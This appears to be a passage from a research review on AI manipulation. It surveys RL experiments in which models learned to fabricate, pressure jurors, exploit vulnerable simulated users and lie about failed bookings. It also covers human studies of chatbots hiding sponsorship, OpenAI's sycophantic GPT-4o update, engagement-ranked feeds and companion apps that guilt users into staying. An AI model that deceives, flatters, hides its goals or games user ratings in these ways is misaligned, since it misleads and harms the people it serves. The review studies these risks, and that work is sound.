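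Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model recognised its own fabrications, by taking false claims it had made in the trials and asking it whether each was true. Later versions of the model accepted more of these claims as true than earlier versions did, especially when answering as prosecutor. This suggests that some of the falsehoods were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Yet when Wei and colleagues trained the model to spot fabrications almost perfectly, its use of prohibited tactics hardly changed.

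Telling the model which tactics were acceptable helped at first, as did training it on honest examples, but much of the benefit faded as it continued to train for persuasion. Wei and colleagues got better results with a penalty that subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of prohibited tactic the model used. Since a stubborn juror's belief could shift by at most 0.9, using three types cancelled out even a complete success. After 200 steps, the two models used 55% to 57% fewer types of prohibited tactic. However, the penalty also limited the smaller model's gain in persuasion to 27%, compared with about 75% when training rewarded belief change alone.

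Combining the penalty with written guidance and honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced prohibited tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. Pressure was easier to remove than falsehood. However, a single model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so some of the apparent improvement may be tactics it missed, as happened with the booking filter.

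### Experiments where manipulation was weak or absent

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings from Williams and colleagues and trained 11 older models of different sizes. Half the users were exploitable. In the therapy-talk setting, larger models were much less likely to encourage harmful behaviour selectively in those users, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Several of the larger chatbots showed little or no such exploitation. In the advice and politics settings, larger models were more exploitative, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

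To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to that in therapy talk only when they also explicitly stated that the user was vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing that a user is seeking approval.

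Safety training explains much of the protection in therapy conversations. Two mid-sized models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. A developer could not have identified the risky models from their first answers. Three of the Qwen chatbots treated the two groups the same at first, yet one of them ended up worse than the two smaller Qwen chatbots. Most safety tests didn't predict the outcome either, but sycophancy tests did in the advice setting, where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

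Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour more consistently than Eshuijs and colleagues did, including in a model with 27 billion parameters, almost twice the size of the largest model Eshuijs and colleagues tested. The training method may explain the difference. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could have a strong effect if a user loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could not reinforce harmful replies if the model never produced any.

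Other negative results are weaker because the training may not have worked. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model to get a buyer to view a house and measured how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, deception was 0.42 before training and 0.44 after. But the model's success at the task fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so this is weak evidence of what a successful seller would learn. Training against deception reduced the deception score to 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the score of an ordinary instruction-trained chatbot. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, half as many as in the Old Bailey experiment.

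Longer conversations have proved difficult to train on. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots were no more harmful than with one or two. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in longer negotiations. Its program searched for the sequence of emotions, such as anger, that would get a buyer the best price from a simulated seller, and buyers using these sequences did better than buyers with no emotional instructions. But the researchers supplied the list of emotions and asked the program to use them, so the experiment can't show whether a negotiator would start using emotions this way unprompted.

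### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the users to be exploitable. If a simulated gambler gives high ratings for encouragement to gamble, we should expect a chatbot to learn to encourage gambling. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that turn out well. They reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings, since a chatbot can learn to target these users even when they make up only 2% of all users.

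This is a good reply to the objection that most people are more sensible, but the chatbot still has to identify the exploitable minority. Suppose that encouraging a harmful act gains one point with an exploitable user and loses one with anybody else. Encouragement then raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. When 2% of users are exploitable, a clue raises the probability above half only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The notes in the 2% experiment separated the two groups almost perfectly, whereas the experiments with weaker clues made half the users exploitable. Targeting would be easier if a wrong guess lost fewer points, or if the chatbot had a long history of conversations with the same person.

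The results of Eshuijs and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the outcome was inevitable. Their exploitable users rewarded harmful encouragement too, but they gave higher ratings for other things, such as being asked questions, and some models earned high ratings while doing little harm.

The booking result depends least on unusual users, because anyone can believe a false confirmation when the error message is hidden. It does require people to rate the conversation before they discover the truth. An operator could remove much of the reward for lying about the booking by asking for ratings after the journey, but this would remove less of the reward for talking people out of booking.

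The trained models may also learn to exploit quirks of a simulation. In most of the settings used by Williams and colleagues, the same type of model played the chatbot and the user. The buyers in "Moloch's Bargain" included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. In the Old Bailey trials, the prosecutor learned to urge the juror to "update your belief", which is more natural to say to a model that reports its belief as a number than to a person. Eshuijs and colleagues found poor agreement between their simulated ratings and those of a second language model. The rates of manipulation in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to the rates among real users, who may also have information that the simulated users lack and punish a false claim.

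Some evidence does come from people, such as El and Zou's survey, although it tested which pitch people preferred, not whether false claims had misled them. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative guide to what training on users' ratings might do, because a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator and can't tailor its approach to them.

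El and Zou point out that a shopper may leave a purchase to a personal agent, an AI system that searches and buys on her behalf. In that case, a seller who trains on simulated buyers may already be practising on something very similar to the actual customer, including its quirks.

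## Experiments with people who talk to language models

Experiments with real people avoid the main weakness of training on simulated users. In most of them, researchers gave a language model a goal, such as selling a particular book, and measured how far the people who talked to it moved towards that goal. The results show how well current models can steer people, but not whether a model would start doing so without being told to.

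### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran the experiment closest to ordinary shopping, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly selected one in five of the books shown to each person to be marked as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and about 20% of people would have picked one by chance.

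Each person shopped in one of five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

- Search placement was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of the results.
- In chat placement, a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- In the persuasion condition, the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship.
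- Labelled persuasion added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of them.
- In subtle persuasion, the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored book without letting the user notice.

The chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random. Three were American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

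| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

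The instruction to persuade accounted for almost all of the effect. Neither putting sponsored books first nor replacing the search page with a chatbot made much difference. The five models didn't differ significantly in any condition, so a shop could probably get similar results from any of them.

To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books that the system had seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, or zero for people who reported no bias. The low scores mostly reflect people who noticed nothing. In the persuasion condition, only 22.3% reported bias, but 80% of the books they picked were sponsored.

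The labelled group's score is harder to interpret. Six in ten people in this group reported no bias, although the sponsored books carried a label. Some of them may have felt that an openly labelled advert didn't count as "bias", the word used in the question.

The chatbots used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book and often tied it to the reader's tastes. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. These caveats and flat descriptions predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during the conversation and some readers may have prompted more sales talk than others.

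### Why subtlety cost persuasion

The instruction to avoid detection cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, still twice the rate expected by chance. The subtle chatbots used some of their most effective tactics less. Flat descriptions were 42 percentage points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones in the persuasion condition, but only 8 points more common with subtle persuasion. Personal recommendations were more common for sponsored books, and that gap fell from 65 points to 33.

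Differences in tactics statistically account for 57% of the lost persuasion. Adding measures of writing style, such as word count, raises this to more than 90%. The most effective tactics were apparently also among the easiest to notice, because a long, enthusiastic paragraph about one book stands out beside four short ones.

However, the subtle chatbots lost some of their influence because the researchers told them to keep all the descriptions similar in length, which ruled out one of the most effective tactics. A system that learned for itself what users notice might keep more of its influence.

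### The book or one dollar

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people who had only gone along with the pitch would have taken the money more often.

That argument is reasonable, but the test is weak. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar. Most evidently cared little about the book they had chosen, and people who care little are probably easier to steer. The offer also compared the book only with cash, so it cannot show whether a reader would have been happier with another book from the catalogue.

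The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had sponsors and repeated the offer. Most people who had kept their book kept it again, but a few valued it less after learning how the chatbot had sold it. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by three points with chat placement. The fall of about one point in the search group was not significant. Among the 404 people in the main persuasion condition, 26 switched from the book to the dollar and five switched the other way.

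### Labels and fuller disclosures

People chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often when they saw the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have some effect, because the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The comparison is also less certain because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate studies about two weeks apart. But even a fall of 15.2 points would leave more than half of the chatbot's influence in place.

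The debriefing results suggest one reason. After the debriefing, the labelled group turned against their books as much as the groups that had received no warning, so they must have learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels. A "Sponsored" label shows which book someone paid to promote, but not that the chatbot's lukewarm remarks about the other four books are part of the promotion.

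Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) later tested this difference more directly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that identified the chatbot as AI. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group knew that they were talking to an AI.

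A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered most, and they warn that people may stop paying attention to such notices after seeing many of them.

Disclosure during the conversation may work better still. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave 488 people an AI adviser with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them saw disclosures in the chat window that tagged manipulative tactics in the adviser's messages, explained the tactics and named the incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the adviser's goal than the beliefs of people who saw no disclosures.

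Participants in a 12-person pilot read the short tags under each message but mostly ignored a detailed side panel, which they found overwhelming. The pilot adviser was so pushy that people noticed the manipulation without help. Smith and colleagues therefore made it subtler for the main experiment. Every adviser in that experiment was manipulative, so it did not test whether similar warnings would also put people off good advice.

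### Manipulative cues and actual influence

In the bookshop experiment, the researchers measured the result of persuasion and then looked at the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their study to measure both from the start. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and gave each of them a question about public policy, investment or health. In the investment task, people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they compared two invented food supplements.

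One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had instructed to push people towards one side by using specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. They call this explicit steering. Under non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, which made the comparison a harder test for the chatbot than neutral information would have been.

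Afterwards, people could act on their views. They could sign a petition, for example, invest part of a small bonus or give some of it up for a trial of the supplement. The results varied a great deal by subject:

- In finance, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more than the cards did, and more people put their bonus into the investment.
- In public policy, both versions changed more beliefs and produced more signatures, but not detectably more donations.
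- In health, the non-explicitly steered chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The explicitly steered one did better than the cards at reversing them.

The health result may be due more to the cards than to the chatbot. The cards in that task were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The study can't separate these explanations.

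Another language model then checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the instructions didn't ask for manipulation. Despite this difference, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or petitions in these conversations. However, explicit steering was more effective at strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing preferences about supplements.

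Some manipulative cues may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. It is unclear which caused which, because a chatbot may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge a chatbot's influence by counting its manipulative cues, because a regulator who did so would miss a model that uses few of them but may be just as effective.

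People in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most other experiments of this kind recruited only British or American participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

### Advisers with and without a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied personal advice. Their 233 participants imagined themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or falling out with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers were a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist, one over budget, and one whose subscription made it cost more in the long run.

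All the advisers ran on GPT-4o. A neutral adviser tried to help. A manipulative adviser had a harmful option as its secret target and earned 100 points for steering the person to it, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third adviser had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Adviser | Moved to a harmful option (financial) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional) |
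|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap is still large. Adding the list of strategies made no difference to how many people moved to a harmful option, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough. That slightly overstates the result, because even the adviser without the list had details of each person's personality and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities. The result is better read as showing that GPT-4o didn't need to be given the tactics.

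In the financial situations, 87% of those who talked to the adviser with only a hidden goal found it helpful, and just 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. But the purchases were imaginary, and it is easier to take bad advice with no money at stake.

A chatbot with no goal had no detectable influence on people's donations in an experiment with real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences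 were not statistically significant.

The chatbot seems to have adapted to its users more than they adapted to it. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it allocated the full amount to charity all 20 times. In conversations with users, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. It endorsed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

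This is further evidence that the goal matters more than the chat format. It also shows that people are poor judges of how much something influences them. Participants found the chatbot convincing although it didn't change what they gave, and they rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A system that steers people by flattering them could therefore avoid suspicion quite easily.

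### Personalisation and information

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in the largest experiment on the question, though many people worry that AI will persuade by learning about each person and exploiting what it finds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, with 707 political issues covered across the conversations. They personalised the models in three ways: they gave the model the person's opinion and reasons, trained it on personalised conversations, and used a second model to select replies to suit the person's views and background. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

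Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Techniques borrowed from psychology, such as reframing the issue in moral terms, sometimes did worse than the simple instruction.

This is consistent with the theoretical case for personalisation, which applies only where people respond very differently to the same message. If most people respond to political facts in roughly the same way, personalisation can add little.

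The small figure also excludes some of the benefit of adapting to a person, because a model without a personal profile can still read what someone types and answer their objection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of this advantage may come from adapting to the person, though a conversation can also include more facts.

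Personalisation may matter more for products, because tastes differ. In the bookshop experiment, a sponsored book was more likely to sell when the chatbot linked it, but not the other books, to the reader's tastes. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Matz and others, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. The evidence is mixed, and the effect of personalisation probably depends on what the model personalises and what it is meant to change.

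About 81% of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false ones. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors probably came from trying to fit in as many claims as possible.

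### Instructions, learning and stakes

In all these experiments except the one on donations, the models tried to steer people because researchers had told them to. The experiments therefore measure models' ability to steer people, while the training experiments test whether manipulation can emerge without such instructions. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, but no single experiment has yet shown a model learning to manipulate from an innocent-looking objective and then changing what real people buy.

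The models also didn't learn from one participant to the next. They could adjust their approach during a conversation, but they started each one with the same instructions and training. A commercial system could use earlier conversations to improve.

Hackenburg and colleagues' work is a partial exception. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. It raised the smaller one from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. The study tested a single round of learning, whereas a company could repeat the process every week.

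The stakes were small too. People stood to lose an e-book, part of a bonus of a few pounds or a slim chance of winning £97. The experiments can't show whether people would examine a pension or a mortgage more carefully, or rely on an adviser even more because the decision is difficult. The researchers also paid people to take part and usually required a minimum number of messages, while a real customer can leave the chat.

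Most experiments involved a single session, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used five conversations in a row to test whether people become wary of a bad adviser over time. The questions covered science, logic and probability, and the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the reliable chatbot (67% of the time) more than the unreliable one (21%). Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, no less than the one that was always right (38%).

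The questions were hard. People in a preliminary test had got only 47% of them right with two options to choose from, so they had little knowledge of their own with which to judge a confident argument. Many people who ask for advice about investments or supplements are in the same position, and they may wait years to find out whether the advice was good. Jones and colleagues also found little sign that true answers are naturally more persuasive. Chatbots arguing for true answers persuaded people more than those arguing for false ones only when the person was already very confident.

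### Whether true facts can manipulate

If language models persuade people mostly by giving them information, some of this influence may not be manipulation, because rational persuasion also works through facts that a person can examine. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a novel set in wartime Warsaw. The chatbot truthfully tells her that a sponsored novel is set there and has excellent ratings, and that some readers found the opening of an equally good unsponsored novel slow. She buys the sponsored one and enjoys it.

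The chatbot arguably did not manipulate her, because it gave her real reasons and she weighed them. Human booksellers and lawyers also choose which facts to mention. If presenting only the true facts that favour one side were always manipulation, most advertising and political argument would be manipulative, and the word would no longer describe anything especially bad.

The shopper in the bookshop experiment assumed that the chatbot had compared the novels for her, but a random draw had decided which one it would praise and which it would criticise. Its praise was therefore no evidence about which book would suit her, though she had every reason to think it was. Each fact it gave was true, but the selection of facts gave her a false belief about the advice. This counts as manipulation on the accounts that define it as hidden influence or as inducing a faulty mental state. Akbulut and colleagues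 likewise require transparent goals for rational persuasion.

This objection is strong when the goal is hidden and much weaker when the listener understands it. Jurors know which side a lawyer is on and can allow for it. A label may not give people the same understanding, as the reactions of the labelled group in the bookshop suggest. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, about half of the chatbot's influence disappeared once people had read its instructions, which gives a rough idea of how much depends on whether people understand the goal. The remaining half may have come from the arguments. Some people may also have dismissed good arguments because they disliked the campaign's methods, in which case ignorance of the goal accounts for less than half of the chatbot's influence.

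The bookshop chatbots kept less strictly to the facts than the one in the Warsaw example. They made claims about a book's reputation that nobody could check against the catalogue 43 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and demonstrably false claims 3 points more often. No condition limited a persuasive chatbot to facts from the catalogue. With such a limit, the share of people who chose a sponsored book would probably have been between the 26.8% for neutral descriptions and the 61.2% for unrestricted persuasion.

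## Studies of systems in commercial use

Companies already run systems that learn from millions of customers, so their products should provide the most relevant evidence on manipulation, but that evidence is hard to interpret. A chatbot that begs users to stay may have learned to do so because begging lengthened conversations. Alternatively, the company may have instructed it to be clingy, or the model may have learned this behaviour from novels and film scripts in its training data. The messages could look the same in each case, and outsiders rarely see the objective, instructions or logs they would need to identify the cause.

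Researchers use two main designs. Some observe a product that learns from its users' behaviour and examine what it has learned to do. Others send prepared messages to a model and score the replies. These scripted tests are easier to run and repeat, but they show only what a system does, not how it came to do it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

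OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes to the model's memory and its use of recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

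A small change in the balance between signals can have this effect. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank reply 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' thumbs ratings give the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 5.9 to 4.5. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.6. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the main signal's share is below two-thirds, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

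The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said it felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

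The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same information as the training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. The test could also select for flattery independently of the training. Carroll and colleagues had warned that engineers can favour manipulative systems by keeping whichever version does best, and here the company released the version that users liked best to everyone.

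The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The problem resembles the one with clickbait, since a single flattering reply is pleasant but a week of them may be irritating or harmful.

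OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence about cause, because the company could see the objective and the logs. It is also consistent with what Williams and colleagues found when they trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The account also gives no figures on how many people changed their beliefs or took bad advice as a result.

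### Feeds ranked by engagement

Outsiders can learn more about social media feeds, because they can compare the posts a feed shows with the ones it leaves out. In 2023, Twitter (now X) published a description of its ranking system. The system predicted how likely a user was to engage with a post in each of ten ways, such as replying to it, reposting it or spending at least two minutes on it.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people wanted the posts that Twitter's ranking selected for them. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their ranked feed before they could read them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed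 in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological feed. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore did well on the company's measure while picking political posts that people said they wanted less.

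The ranking also increased the anger expressed in posts by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political posts. The ranked posts were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, depending on who wrote them, and made readers feel worse about their opponents. Readers of the ranked feed reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave them happier and less angry, because they assumed that contented users come back more often.

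Because the comparison involves the same people at the same moment, differences between people who like ranked feeds and people who don't cannot explain the result. The audit shows what the ranking selected, not whether the feed changed anyone's politics, so it is not evidence for the kind of plan in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where a recommender made users more partisan to get more clicks later. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of their ranking algorithms on polarisation over periods of up to three months.

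Asking people what they want would not solve every problem either. Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed from the posts each person wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. They had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a real platform, with more posts, might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

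A later study of X suggests how a feed can work against its users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote ones that expressed values people held less strongly (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

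Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to tended to conflict with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who replies to disagree with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it, and reply to those too.

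An objective that counts a furious reply as a success would be enough to create such a loop, without any plan to upset anyone. But Epstein and colleagues didn't test whether replies caused the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from 961 actions by 149 people. The loop is a plausible explanation, and X could test it much more easily than outsiders can, by changing the weight on replies for a random group of users.

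### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support, and many earn money from subscriptions or advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, they found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A company can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

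De Freitas and colleagues then held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the customer and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation. No real customer sent the goodbyes, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The study is therefore a scripted test, but of the products that customers use and not just the underlying models.

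| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted that it had more to say, or described it physically holding the user back.

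To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a research chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

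| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

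Manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×", according to the abstract. This is accurate for the number of messages, but the figure is so large partly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost none. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds to the conversation. In another experiment, the manipulation worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to depend on a close relationship.

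Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry users sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people replied at least once after a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. When the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, a third reacted negatively, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

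An operator that counts messages would record these angry retorts as engagement, much as X's ranking may count furious replies. An operator that also counted cancellations would have reason to avoid the clingiest messages. It would have no such reason to avoid messages that hinted at something left to say, because these kept people longest and did not detectably increase their intention to quit. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that their mild dark patterns worked without provoking much objection. A system that optimised for long-term use could settle on such tactics because users barely object to them.

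De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' replies came from training for engagement, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of other training. Each test used a new account or a fresh conversation, so the chatbots had little chance to learn what worked on that customer, and any relevant learning must have happened earlier, with other people.

De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulation on Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium extras, and see this as a sign that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. They may be right, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways. Character.ai, for example, offers millions of characters created by its users, and one may plead with people to stay because its creator wrote it as a jealous boyfriend. The company would still be responsible for offering the character, but the pleading would not be evidence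 of optimisation.

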